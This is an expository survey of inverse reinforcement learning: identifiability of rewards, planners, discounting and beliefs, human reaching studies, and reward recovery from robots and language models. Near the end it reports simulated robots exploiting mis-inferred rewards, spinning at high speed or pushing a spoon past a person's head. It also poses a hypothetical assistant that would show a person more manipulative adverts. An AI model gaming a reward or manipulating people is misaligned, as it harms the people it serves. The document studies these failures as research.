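An observer usually fits a model by minimising the negative log of the probability it gives to the observed answers. If this function is convex, an algorithm can't get stuck in a false minimum. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals, no sensible four-answer model makes the function convex in the differences for every answer. A model is sensible here if its most likely answer is "equal" when the differences are zero, "incomparable" when they are huge and conflicting, and "better" or "worse" when they are huge and agree.

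The proof uses a line that runs from extreme conflict in one direction, through equality, to extreme conflict in the other. By convexity, a probability can level off above zero at both ends only if it is constant along the line.

1. "Incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above ¼, and it must be constant.
2. "Equal" has to beat it in the middle, so that constant is below ½. "Equal" also has to lose at the ends, which convexity allows only if its probability falls to zero there.
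3. "Better" and "worse" then share more than ½ at each end. Neither can exceed "incomparable", so both are above zero and must be constant too.
4. With three of the probabilities constant, "equal" is also constant, and therefore zero everywhere. But it was supposed to be the likeliest answer in the middle.

With their own model, an algorithm that stops at a false minimum may have an error that more data won't remove. Their bound on this error grows with the share of "incomparable" answers. For two goals, the observer can avoid false minima by guessing which goal favoured which drive in each such answer, then solving a convex problem for each consistent set of guesses. With 100 "incomparable" answers, this takes at most 4,951 problems for three features, but up to 3.9 million for five. It's an open question whether an efficient method exists for three goals.

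Even at the true minimum, the number of comparisons the bound requires for a given accuracy grows as d³k², so doubling the number of goals, d, multiplies it by eight. The bound applies to the accuracy of the predicted answers, since no amount of data removes the rotations.

### A judge with hidden weights

A judge may instead add the goals up, using weights that the observer doesn't know. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, assume that such a judge is noisily rational, and so prefers the first of two drives with probability

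1/(1 + exp(−η w·Δ))

where Δ lists the differences on the d goals, w the hidden weights, and η is 1/β. This judge always picks a side. They also assume that one w governs the answers, and that the differences span every direction and have a length of at most B. They claim that the observer can recover the whole range of admissible weights to within an angle ε, and approximate the Pareto-optimal outcomes, from a number of comparisons proportional to

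d ln(1/δ)/ε²

where δ is the chance of failure. They also claim that no method can improve on d/ε².

Their argument does not support these claims. The calculation takes each drive's value on every goal as given, so only the weights are unknown, and the goals serve as features in an ordinary weighted sum. An observer who knew these values and how the environment works could compute the Pareto-optimal outcomes without asking the judge anything.

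The dependence on ε is also wrong. The proof uses d ln(1/δ)/ε′² comparisons to bound the error in the fitting loss by ε′, then shows that the error in the weights is proportional to √ε′. To get the weights to within ε, ε′ must be about ε², which raises the number of comparisons to d ln(1/δ)/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, this is 100 times the stated figure. A sharper analysis can restore the 1/ε² dependence, but Cherukuri and Lala do not give one.

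The number of comparisons needed also grows faster than linearly in d. If η = 1 and each comparison involves a difference of 1 on a single goal, estimating one weight with a standard error of 0.1 again takes at least 400 comparisons. For ten weights to have a combined error of 0.1, each needs a standard error of 0.032, which takes at least 4,000 comparisons per weight and 40,000 in all. Twenty weights need at least 160,000, so doubling d quadruples the data. The proof gives linear growth because it treats the curvature of the fitting loss as a constant, but when the differences have limited length, the curvature must shrink at least as fast as 1/d.

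Recovering a range of weights raises a further problem, because a judge with a single weight vector w reveals only one direction, however the observer divides up the answers. The proof needs about (1/ε)^(d−1) separate estimates spread across the range, or 10,000 for five goals at ε = 0.1, but its total doesn't include the work of making them.

The proof of the lower bound compares a judge with weights (1, 0, 0, …) to one with weights (cos ε, sin ε, 0, …). But it sets the second weight to zero for both, which removes most of the difference between them. Correcting this gives a lower bound of d/ε² comparisons if the pairs arrive at random. An observer who chose the pairs would need only about 1/ε² comparisons to tell these two judges apart.

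### Many people with the same goals

People may have the same goals but weight them differently. *Inverse multi-objective optimisation* tries to recover the shared goals from many people's choices, without knowing anyone's weights.

Assuming that everyone has the same objective and that their choices differ only by noise can give absurd results. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2018) gives an example in which people want to keep two quantities small. The possible choices form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2). Some people choose points near the second corner and others near the third, depending on which quantity matters more to them. The average choice, (0.375, 0.375), lies inside the triangle, where only someone indifferent to both quantities would choose a point. If the observer requires a point on the boundary,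 the best fit is (0.5, 0.5). A single objective explains that point only if everyone wants both quantities to be as *large* as possible.

Dong and Zeng instead look for goals whose set of Pareto-optimal choices lies close to the observed choices. They call a problem identifiable when no other candidate set of goals has a Pareto-optimal set that contains the true one. They prove that if the problem is identifiable, the choices are noiseless and the goals are strongly convex, the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow. The choices must also cover enough of the Pareto-optimal set, because the observer could not tell two candidates apart if every choice came from a part they share. If different weights always lead to different choices, the observer can also recover each person's weights.

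The condition can fail even with two well-behaved goals. In one example, a new problem keeps the first goal, changing only its units, and replaces the second with a mixture of five parts the second goal to one part the first. Normally this would rule out the choices of people who care almost entirely about the second goal. But neither variable can go below zero, and everyone who puts at least five sixths of the weight on the second goal ends up at (0, 0) anyway. The two problems therefore have the same Pareto-optimal choices. A person who weights the original goals equally appears, under the new problem, to put 60% of the weight on the mixture.

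Recovering the goals is harder when their number is unknown. If the goals are strictly convex, every choice that was Pareto optimal remains so after another goal is added, because some people might give the new goal no weight. An observer therefore can't rule out an extra goal from these choices alone.

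## Unknown reasoning, beliefs and planning horizon

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the driver turns her objective into action. She was either optimal or noisy in a known way, her discount factor was known, and her beliefs about the roads were correct. Real observers have to guess all of this. Suppose she takes the motorway to work although a back road is ten minutes faster. She may like the motorway, she may never have heard of the back road, or she may have stopped thinking about her route years ago. An observer who treats her choice as sensible has to add a component to her objective, such as a liking for motorways, which isn't needed if the choice is treated as a mistake.

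### Pairs that fit any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a *planner* p as a function that maps a reward function R to a policy p(R). The planner therefore contains all the agent's habits, biases and false beliefs. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

They prove that for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that makes the two fit. The proof takes one line: let the planner return π whatever reward it receives. For a driver who always takes the fastest road, the pairs that fit include these:

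| Planner | Reward | Components in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best road | Saving time | One |
| Takes the worst road | Wasting time | One |
| Takes the road she always takes, whatever she wants | Zero everywhere | None |
| Takes the turn with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each turn she in fact takes, 0 for the others | One for every junction |

Building new roads doesn't help an observer tell whether a driver is maximising a reward or minimising its opposite, because both drivers would make the same choice on any road. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, and a state can include everything that has happened so far.

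The mistake can cause a large loss. Suppose an assistant has to choose between a road that takes 20 minutes and one that takes 60, and doesn't know whether the driver wants the shorter trip or the longer one. Either road could be the wrong choice by 40 minutes. Tossing a coin gives an average loss of 20 minutes whichever trip the driver wants, and no other rule guarantees a smaller average loss. In general, any policy's losses under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst that any policy could achieve under R, so at least one of the two losses is at least half that gap.

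### Would the simplest pair be the right one?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that when many pairs of planner and reward function fit an agent's behaviour, preferring the simplest doesn't select the right one. They measure a pair's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it.

Two short steps turn the program for the simplest pair that fits the behaviour into a program for the driver with fixed habits. The first step runs the planner on the reward to get the policy, and the second wraps the policy in a planner that ignores its input. The greedy driver in the last row of the table needs only a similar wrapper. Each of these pairs is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest one, where c is the length of the extra steps. Reversing both the planner and the reward also changes the length by at most c bits.

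The argument depends on the programming language. A language could reserve the program "0" for the true pair, which would make that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which the extra steps are short, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

A difference of c bits may also matter more than it sounds. In the usual way of turning lengths into probabilities, each extra bit halves the probability, so a difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. The proof shows that the lengths are close, but it doesn't establish which pair is shorter or that a preference for short programs would rank the pairs equally.

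To show that such a preference picks a wrong pair, we would need to know that the true pair is clearly longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture. They point out that human biases are systematic and intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner has to include such details, as well as which behaviour counts as a mistake. People's judgements about mistakes differ between cultures and even with the order of the questions. On this view, the true pair contains a lot of information that the policy doesn't.

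The conjecture looks false for simple agents. In a city with a million junctions and four possible turns at each, listing the agent's turn at every junction takes two million bits. If the agent always takes the shortest route to one place, naming that place takes 20 bits, and a route-finding program is far shorter than the list. The shortest program for the habit planner would then contain the true planner and the true reward, plus a wrapper, so the true pair would be among the shortest and the others would be only slightly longer. The conjecture is more plausible for people, whose wants and habits may not separate so neatly, but no one can check it by measuring, because no program can compute these shortest lengths in general.

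Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the idea work. If programs are also penalized for running slowly, the habit planner still does well, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. If the planner and the reward must be about equally complex, the pairs in the last two rows fail, but a mixture passes in which the driver follows habits in half the city and greedily collects rewards in the other half.

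### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree in their judgements of each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

Such an assumption can be very modest. Suppose the driver makes a single noisy choice, and the noise level β can be negative, meaning that she takes worse roads more often than better ones. Her choices reveal only the rewards divided by β, so β = −2 with the sign of every reward reversed fits as well as β = 2. If we assume that she does what she wants more often than the opposite, β must be positive, and only the scale of the rewards remains unknown.

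Many researchers go further and allow for a few specific biases. Skalse and Abate list work on agents with unusual attitudes to risk and on agents who discount *hyperbolically*, multiplying the value of a reward t hours away by 1/(1 + t) instead of by a constant factor per hour. Suppose a delivery driver chooses between two equally long routes, one of which passes a café after three hours. Eating a doughnut there is worth 6 to her at the time, and skipping it is worth 10 an hour later.

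- At the start of the shift, the doughnut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 and skipping it is worth 10/5 = 2, so she takes the route without the café.
- If roadworks divert her past the café, the doughnut is worth 6 when she gets there and skipping it is worth 10/2 = 5, so she stops.

With a constant discount factor, she would make the same comparison at both times. An observer who allows only constant discounting therefore has to add a component to her objective, such as a dislike of the café route. Both explanations fit, but her choices on days when the café is shut can distinguish them. A driver who dislikes the route will still avoid it, while one who was avoiding temptation no longer has a reason to. This test works only because the observer has limited the possible planners; otherwise, some planner would explain either result.

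A similar ambiguity arises when someone changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose the driver buys a sports car after seeing a manipulative advert. She may be rational and have a conditional goal, which is to own the car if she has seen the advert. Or her goals may be unchanged, and the advert may have overridden her reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations fit her behaviour. An assistant that accepted the first explanation would have a reason to show her more adverts.

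Some evidence suggests that better models of an agent's biases make the inferred reward more accurate. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 experimental study in which wrong models of the agent's decisions led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them. They also describe a 2019 attempt to learn the planner from data instead of specifying it, which met significant practical difficulties.

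An observer could also look for evidence inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker, but Bob has been playing as if his is stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe her hand is better, or want to flatter Bob by losing and believe his is better. The two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, we could read the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below 50%. But we would have to be sure that a variable called "cards" represents the cards, and establishing the equivalent for a human brain is much harder.

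### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of an agent's reasoning will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate find that whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward depends on the kind of error in the model.

Misjudging the agent's noise level does little harm, because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only error in the model of a noisily rational agent that always preserves the ranking of all policies.

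If the observer only wants to know which policy is best, the model can be much less accurate, as long as the real agent takes the best action more often than any other. For example, suppose the driver takes the better of two roads on 90% of mornings, whether it saves her one minute or thirty. An observer who assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 infers a gap of 2.2 in both cases, and so gets the sizes wrong but still identifies the better road.

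It is riskier to assume that the agent is perfectly optimal. Under that assumption, an observer who sees the driver miss her exit one morning in twenty must conclude that missing it is as good as taking it. Skalse and Abate find that this model tolerates no errors.

Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. Suppose β = 1 and the driver takes the river road on 50.5% of mornings, which implies that the river road's reward is 0.02 higher. If the observer measures 49.5%, they will infer a slight dislike of the river instead of a slight liking. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness, but their proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent. They suggest excluding rewards below some minimum size.

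Errors in the assumed discount factor or environment are more worrying. Skalse and Abate use a distance between reward functions that is 0 when the two rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. After removing shaping and scale, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the reward functions. If the observer assumes a discount factor even slightly different from the agent's, they cannot guarantee any distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. This result holds for all three standard models of the agent and any environment in which actions make a difference.

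To see how a small error can have such a large effect, suppose the driver can hire a van by leaving a £1,000 deposit, which she gets back one step later. With γ = 0.99, the delay costs her £10. An observer who assumes γ = 0.98 thinks it costs her £20, and so overestimates the van's value to her by £10. If she would really pay £5 to avoid driving a van, the observer concludes that she would pay £5 to drive one. With a £10,000 deposit, the same error in γ would shift the estimate by £100. Since offsetting rewards like the deposit and its return could be arbitrarily large, no error in γ is small enough to be safe in every case.

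These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate don't estimate how common they are. The danger is greatest when an objective contains large rewards and penalties that nearly cancel over time, such as the price of a car and its resale value. It is much smaller when all the rewards are modest.

The same limit of 0.5 applies to errors in the transition probabilities. Suppose one road saves time worth 5 but carries a small risk of an accident, and the driver's choices show that she values it 5 less than the other road. The risk must then lower the road's value by 10. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, an accident counts as a loss of 10,000 to her. An observer who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 will instead infer a loss of 100,000.

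### Unknown planning horizons

Doctors who share the same aim may treat patients differently because some look further ahead than others. An observer who assumes that they all discount the future equally will explain the difference by attributing different objectives to them.

An agent's choices may not show how far ahead it looks. Suppose a driver's behaviour reveals that a bakery three steps ahead is worth 3.65 to her now. If her discount factor γ is 0.9, the bread will be worth 5 when she gets there, and if γ is 0.5, it will be worth 29. A second bakery with equally good bread, one step ahead, would distinguish the two cases, because it would be worth 4.5 to her now in the first and 14.6 in the second. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a review of the field's two traditions, cites a general result of this kind, that the discount factor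 is identifiable if the agent's beliefs are correct and the rewards satisfy certain restrictions.

Another approach is to watch several agents with the same reward but different discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied this case when the observer knows neither the reward nor any of the discount factors. They assume that the agents have the usual randomness bonus. For any guess at the discount factors, finding a reward that explains all the agents' behaviour means solving a set of linear equations, which may have no solution if the guess is wrong. With K agents, n states and m actions, there are Kmn equations and (K + 1)n unknowns, so each new agent normally adds more equations than unknowns.

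Their smallest test world has four states. From the start, an expert can try for a reward of 10 that ends the task, with a 95% chance of success at each attempt. It can also try to collect a smaller reward on the way, either 6 with a 90% chance or 7 with a 60% chance. Detours take longer, so they appeal to patient experts.

For every pair of discount factors they tried, Yao and colleagues found a reward that perfectly fitted the behaviour of two experts. They then tested these rewards in 100 new versions of the task with random success rates and discount factors. About 40% of the rewards transferred badly, with an error above 0.5, meaning that an agent following one lost on average more than half of the value it could have obtained.

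With three experts, a reward fitted their behaviour only when all three discount factors were correct, and the same was true in two larger grid worlds. This is encouraging, but the search tried discount factors in steps of 0.01 and could have missed fits between them. That is a real concern in the four-state world, where only the start offers a meaningful choice, so three experts supply six independent log-odds, no more than the number of unknown rewards and discount factors. Rawat and Rust cite the study as showing that experts with different horizons identify both the rewards and the discount factors, which is more than it proves. Yao and colleagues leave the general conditions for identifying both to future work.

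Even when only one answer fits exactly, an algorithm may not find it. For experts with discount factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 in the four-state world, Yao and colleagues' method estimated 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98. It still ranked the experts correctly by patience in all three worlds. The recovered reward lost 21% of the attainable value in new versions of the four-state world, but only 4% and 0% in new versions of the other two. The estimates are inexact partly because the method matches the experts' average behaviour only within a tolerance, which allows more rewards than the exact equations do.

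Perfectly optimal experts reveal less about their horizons. In the four-state world, going straight for the 10 is best for every discount factor up to 0.43, so an observer who sees such an expert do this learns only that its discount factor is in that range.

### Dislike or false belief?

A driver with β = 1 can take the high street, which would save her time worth 4, or a back road. She takes the high street on only 12% of mornings, so she must rank it 2 below the back road. She may dislike it, or she may think that it is often closed, in which case trying it would cost her an extra 12. If d is the strength of her dislike and q the probability she gives to finding it closed, then

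4 − 12q − d = −2, so d + 12q = 6

Observing her on more mornings won't distinguish d from q, but the explanations predict different behaviour if the council puts up a sign saying the street is open and she believes it.

| Explanation | Dislike (d) | Believed chance of closure (q) | Takes the high street now | Takes it after the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes the street | 6 | 0% | 12% | 12% |
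| She mildly dislikes it and has doubts | 3 | 25% | 12% | 73% |
| She has no feelings about it | 0 | 50% | 12% | 98% |
| She loves it but is sure it is closed | −6 | 100% | 12% | Over 99% |

Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then measure how often the street is closed and use that frequency as q. If the street is never closed, this gives d = 6. For the driver in the third row, the observer would mistake a false belief for a dislike and add a component that her objective doesn't have. The assumption is least plausible for choices that agents avoid, because a driver who thinks a street is closed stays away from it and doesn't find out that it is open.

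If the observer knows the reward, the agent's choices can reveal its beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of where professional tennis players choose to serve. The observer can reasonably assume that a server cares only about winning the game. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the choice of direction then shows what the server believes about the chance of winning with each serve.

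Without such help, the unknowns far outnumber the data. In the town with 100 states and four actions, the observer already had to find 400 rewards from 300 numbers. Adding the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about where each action leads from each state brings the number of unknowns to more than 40,000. Rawat and Rust make the same kind of count, and credit several papers, including Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), with showing that behaviour alone can't determine rewards, beliefs and discounting together.

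Econometricians therefore usually treat the beliefs and the discount factor as known. That still leaves the ambiguity from shaping. To remove it, they often assume that in every state the observer also knows the reward of one action, called the *anchor*, an approach that Kang associates with Magnac and Thesmar. If a* is the anchor in state s, the formula for the reward of an agent with the randomness bonus rearranges to

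V(s) = r(s,a*) − β ln π(a*|s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a*) V(s′)

This gives one equation and one unknown value for each state, and the system has a unique solution because γ is below 1. Once the observer has the values, the same formula gives all the other rewards.

Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is risky because a wrong anchor still fits the behaviour perfectly. For example, the driver's only reward is 10 for arriving at the office with a coffee. Suppose the observer correctly assumes that going straight to the office is worth 0, but also assumes that the drive from the café to the office is worth 0. The calculation then gives a reward of 9 for driving to the café and nothing for the coffee. These rewards reproduce her behaviour exactly, but predict that she will keep going to the café on days when she knows it has run out of coffee.

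## Experiments on people, simulated robots and language models

A wrong objective can reproduce behaviour exactly, so a good fit doesn't show that an observer has found the right one. With a simulated robot or a language model, researchers can choose the true objective and compare it with the recovered one. Nobody knows the true objective behind a person's movements, so researchers can only test how well a proposed objective fits and whether another would fit as well.

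### Reaching for a bar

When people reach for something, their hands follow much the same path each time, although the shoulder and elbow could move the hand there in many other ways. Movement scientists often explain this by supposing that the nervous system minimises some quantity. They have proposed many candidates, which are hard to choose between because they predict similar paths for reaches to a fixed point.

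Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, therefore replaced the point with a tall vertical bar. The costs disagree much more about where and how to touch a bar. Twenty people looked at it, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip at any height they liked. They did this 20 times from each of five starting postures, for a total of 2,000 movements. The observer's list had eight costs:

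| Cost | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Hand jerk | Sudden changes in the hand's acceleration |
| Angle jerk | Sudden changes in the joints' acceleration |
| Angle acceleration | Acceleration of the joints |
| Torque | Turning force at the joints |
| Torque change | Rapid changes in that force |
| Energy | Mechanical work done at the joints |
| Geodesic | Long paths, with length measured by kinetic energy |
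| Effort | Strong nerve signals to the muscles |

The researchers searched for one set of weights per person that would cover all five postures. The search guesses a set of weights, computes the best movement under those weights, compares it with the person's average path, and adjusts the weights.

For 15 of the 20 people, the recovered objective was essentially a mixture of energy and angle acceleration. Across all 20, energy made up about 40% of the total cost, and the two costs for smooth joint movement (angle acceleration and angle jerk) made up about 35%. These shares are more informative than the weights, which depend on each cost's units. For the most typical participant, the geodesic cost had a sizeable weight but contributed less than 1% of the total.

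The mixture fitted better than either main cost alone because the two costs produce opposite errors. From two of the starting postures, people's fingers either closely followed a straight line to the bar or arched slightly above it.

| Cost | Average error in the height reached | Predicted path from those two postures |
|---|---|---|
| Angle acceleration only | 5 cm | Sags well below the line |
| Energy only | 11 cm | Arches too far above it |
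| Both | 8 cm | Close to the real paths |

Minimising angle acceleration makes the shoulder and elbow turn in fixed proportion to each other. Minimising energy can leave one joint still while only the other moves. Most people did something in between. Angle acceleration alone still predicted the height more accurately than the mixture of angle acceleration and energy did.

Adding costs to a model can't worsen its fit, so a better fit is weak evidence that people combine costs. Berret and colleagues partly dealt with this by modelling everyone with the same two costs in the same ratio, ten to one. This fixed mixture still predicted the finger's path better than any single cost did, but they had chosen the ratio using the same movements.

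### Would another mixture fit as well?

The experiment ruled out several simple explanations. Minimising torque alone predicted unrealistic paths, and minimising effort alone often predicted that the hand would move in the wrong direction. When the researchers fitted only the two postures in the table, mixtures that left out energy could not reproduce the upward arch.

But the experiment didn't rule out other mixtures. Berret and colleagues usually got similar answers when they restarted the search from different weights, which is some evidence that the answer is unique but doesn't prove it. They acknowledge this, and add that the search could have stopped at a local optimum. Since angle acceleration and angle jerk are so similar, they claim only that people minimise some form of "joint smoothness".

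A later analysis of data from the same experiment found a different mixture. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) used movements from 15 people and seven costs. They dropped effort and the two jerk costs, added the speeds of the hand and the joints, and let the weights change during the movement. Angle acceleration dominated, especially near the start and end, and torque change contributed less. In the 2011 analysis, energy had been the largest part and torque change had contributed almost nothing.

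The new costs fitted the joint angles better. With separate weights for each person and posture, the average error was 9.6 degrees, compared with 15.4 for the fixed weights of the earlier method. Mehrdad and colleagues also used 75 movements to learn a single schedule of weights for every person and starting posture. They report that it reduced the error by 27%, but their figures for the five postures average 12.5 degrees against 15.7, a reduction of 20%, which is still good for a single schedule.

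It is less clear that the weights are right, because there are so many of them. The method allows a new set of seven weights for every two samples. A 0.7-second movement recorded 100 times a second would have 70 samples and need 245 weights. Two joints over 70 steps give only about 140 equations of the kind used for the driver's steering, and repeating the movement from the same posture adds little except noise. Many schedules of weights could therefore explain one person's reach from one posture. A schedule shared across five postures has to satisfy about 700 equations, so it could be unique in principle, but similar costs would still be hard to tell apart.

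The same team ran a smaller study of two people, *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025). They split each movement into one, six or eight sections, each with its own weights. As the number of weights grew, the error on the movements used for fitting fell from 10.4 degrees to 6.4 and then 5.6. The error on other movements, including the second person's, was about 8 degrees.

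A direct test of uniqueness needs an arm whose true weights are known. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* used a simulated arm and five costs: three from the 2011 list (torque, torque change and angle jerk) plus the speeds of the hand and the joints. The recovered movement sometimes matched the true one even though the recovered weights were wrong, but only at a few of the noise levels tested. The weights were inferred from only one movement. The 2011 experiment used five postures, which should have helped to separate the costs, although the simulation doesn't show by how much.

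Even without noise, a movement may not determine the weights that produced it. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (Bečanović, Miller and colleagues, 2022) studies costs for which each mixture has exactly one best movement, but a whole set of mixtures can share that movement. This can happen when the movement gives fewer equations than there are weights to find, as with the three roads.

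Bečanović and colleagues propose a different check, measuring how close any mixture of the listed costs can come to the observed movement. If even the best mixture is far off, the list is missing something important. But even if a list passes, many different mixtures of its costs may fit the movement.

Other experiments give less support to mixtures. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* (2016), the paths predicted by a composite cost differed from people's paths by 5.5 cm on average, while those predicted by a cost based only on the arm's motion differed by 6.2 cm. The difference between the two costs was not statistically significant. With an energy cost alone, the error was 15.5 cm.

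Whether an observer can tell two objectives apart also depends on the assumed model of the body. *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback* (2023) compared minimum effort with minimum jerk in simulations of people handling complex objects. The two objectives produced distinct movements until the researchers added impedance, the arm's tendency to resist being pushed off course. With this more realistic model, both objectives matched human behaviour equally well.

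### Robots that learned from comparisons

Researchers know the true reward for a simulated robot, so they can check the recovered reward against it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to infer a reward from comparisons between pairs of movements. In each pair, they labelled the movement with the higher true reward as better. They then trained a robot to maximise the inferred reward and measured how often it completed the task.

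With 52,326 pairs for each task, the inferred rewards ranked new pairs very accurately, but the robots did badly:

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the inferred reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun at high speed. This happened because the inferred reward was wrong, not because training failed to optimise it. Spinning scored 45.0 on that reward, while a competent policy scored only 3.4.

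More data of the same kind didn't solve the problem. With 780, 7,140 and 52,326 pairs, the reaching robot succeeded 4%, 5% and 10% of the time, but its average score on the true reward was worst with the largest set.

### Why high accuracy was misleading

The new pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. Tien and colleagues replaced varying shares of a skilled robot's actions, from none to all, with random ones, so the movements ranged from expert to aimless. High accuracy showed that the inferred reward could rank movements like these, but not how it would rank movements that neither a skilled robot nor a random one would make, such as very fast spinning.

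A small error can cause this. Suppose an inferred reward scores distance to the target correctly but also adds 0.05 for each unit of speed. If distances in the data vary by up to 2 and speeds by up to 1, speed changes the reward by at most 0.05 and rarely reverses a comparison. But a robot that learns to spin at a speed of 100 gets a bonus of 5, more than it could lose by staying away from the target. In the real experiment, speed was slightly correlated with the true reward, and the network had learned a slight preference for it.

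Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between inferred and true rewards, where zero means a match. On the training movements, a larger network came closer to the true reward (0.210) than a smaller one (0.233). On the movements that robots made when trained on the inferred rewards, the larger network was further away (0.707 against 0.598). Choosing the network that fit the training data better would therefore have meant choosing the one that was less accurate on the trained robots' movements.

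### Too many features, or too few

Speed was one of several irrelevant features in the reaching task. At each moment the network received 13 numbers, of which only five affected the true reward. The other eight described the joints' angles and speeds and the target's position. In tests with 7,140 pairs, performance fell almost linearly as the researchers left more of these irrelevant features in the input, and removing all eight improved it greatly.

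Removing them also made the network slightly more accurate on new pairs. The data therefore contained some evidence that these features didn't matter, but not enough for the network to ignore them. The problem is narrow margins, as with the two petrol prices that differed by only 1%. In the simulated robot arm with two to six candidate features, the extra features reduced accuracy only a little because the observer could keep watching until it had told them apart.

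Removing irrelevant features did not help the feeding robot, because the main error was in how the learned reward used a relevant one. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the person's mouth. Almost all the training movements approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction. As a result, the robot pushed the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head.

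Leaving out a relevant feature was worse. When Tien and colleagues hid the food's location, success in the feeding task fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward without seeing the food still succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information was needed to infer the reward but not to do the task.

In the itch-scratching task, a successful scratch requires the robot to touch the right place, move far enough from the previous point of contact, and avoid pressing too hard. The network had all the measurements needed to identify a successful scratch, but it failed even with more data, a larger network, error-free comparisons and no irrelevant features. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched successfully. The new feature could be calculated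 from the others, so it added no information, but it replaced a complicated combination of conditions with a single number.

A simpler objective was easier to recover. In a task where a simulated cheetah had to run, the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed. The rewards inferred from the two larger sets of comparisons roughly agreed with the true reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the reward's simplicity, which is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of components.

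Noise didn't help either, although a noisily rational agent can reveal how much better one option is than another. When the researchers simulated such a judge, about 3% of the labels were wrong, and the robots performed much worse even though accuracy on new pairs stayed high. This is probably because most pairs differed so much that the judge almost always gave the same answer, which left few close choices for estimating the size of a difference.

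The failures show why an observer should train a new agent on an inferred reward and see what it does. Tien and colleagues penalised the robot for leaving the training data, to keep it near familiar movements, but the robot exploited errors in the combined reward and did even worse. Four years later, researchers ran the same kind of check on language models, with much better results.

### Extracting a reward from a language model

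Beigi and colleagues tried to work out what a language model had learned to maximise, using only its answers and those of the original model it was trained from. Their method, IR³, trains a new network to score five answers to a prompt, one from the trained model and four from the original, and to give the trained model's answer the highest score.

The earlier example shows why this reveals the reward. Training raised the probability of a long answer from 10% to 23% and lowered that of a short one from 90% to 77%. Suppose the observer has one long and one short answer, one from each model. The probability that the trained model wrote the long answer and the original wrote the short one is proportional to 0.23 × 0.90 = 0.207. For the opposite case it is 0.77 × 0.10 = 0.077. The first case is 2.7 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, which is the gap between the two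 rewards. The network can learn this gap from examples without access to the models' probabilities.

This relies on the formula for training with a reference-model penalty, so it also cannot determine the scale of the reward or how rewards compare between prompts.

The researchers knew the true reward because they had themselves trained versions of Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on five existing reward models. They compared each reward model's scores with the recovered ones. They also trained new models on the recovered rewards and asked GPT-4 to choose between these models' answers and those of the original trained models. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4 had no overall preference.

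| True reward model | Rank correlation with the recovered reward | Pairs of answers ranked the same way | Win rate of the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 88% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 86% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 84% | 45.8% |

(The paper's introduction says that the correlation was at least 0.89 in every case, but its own results show this for only one.)

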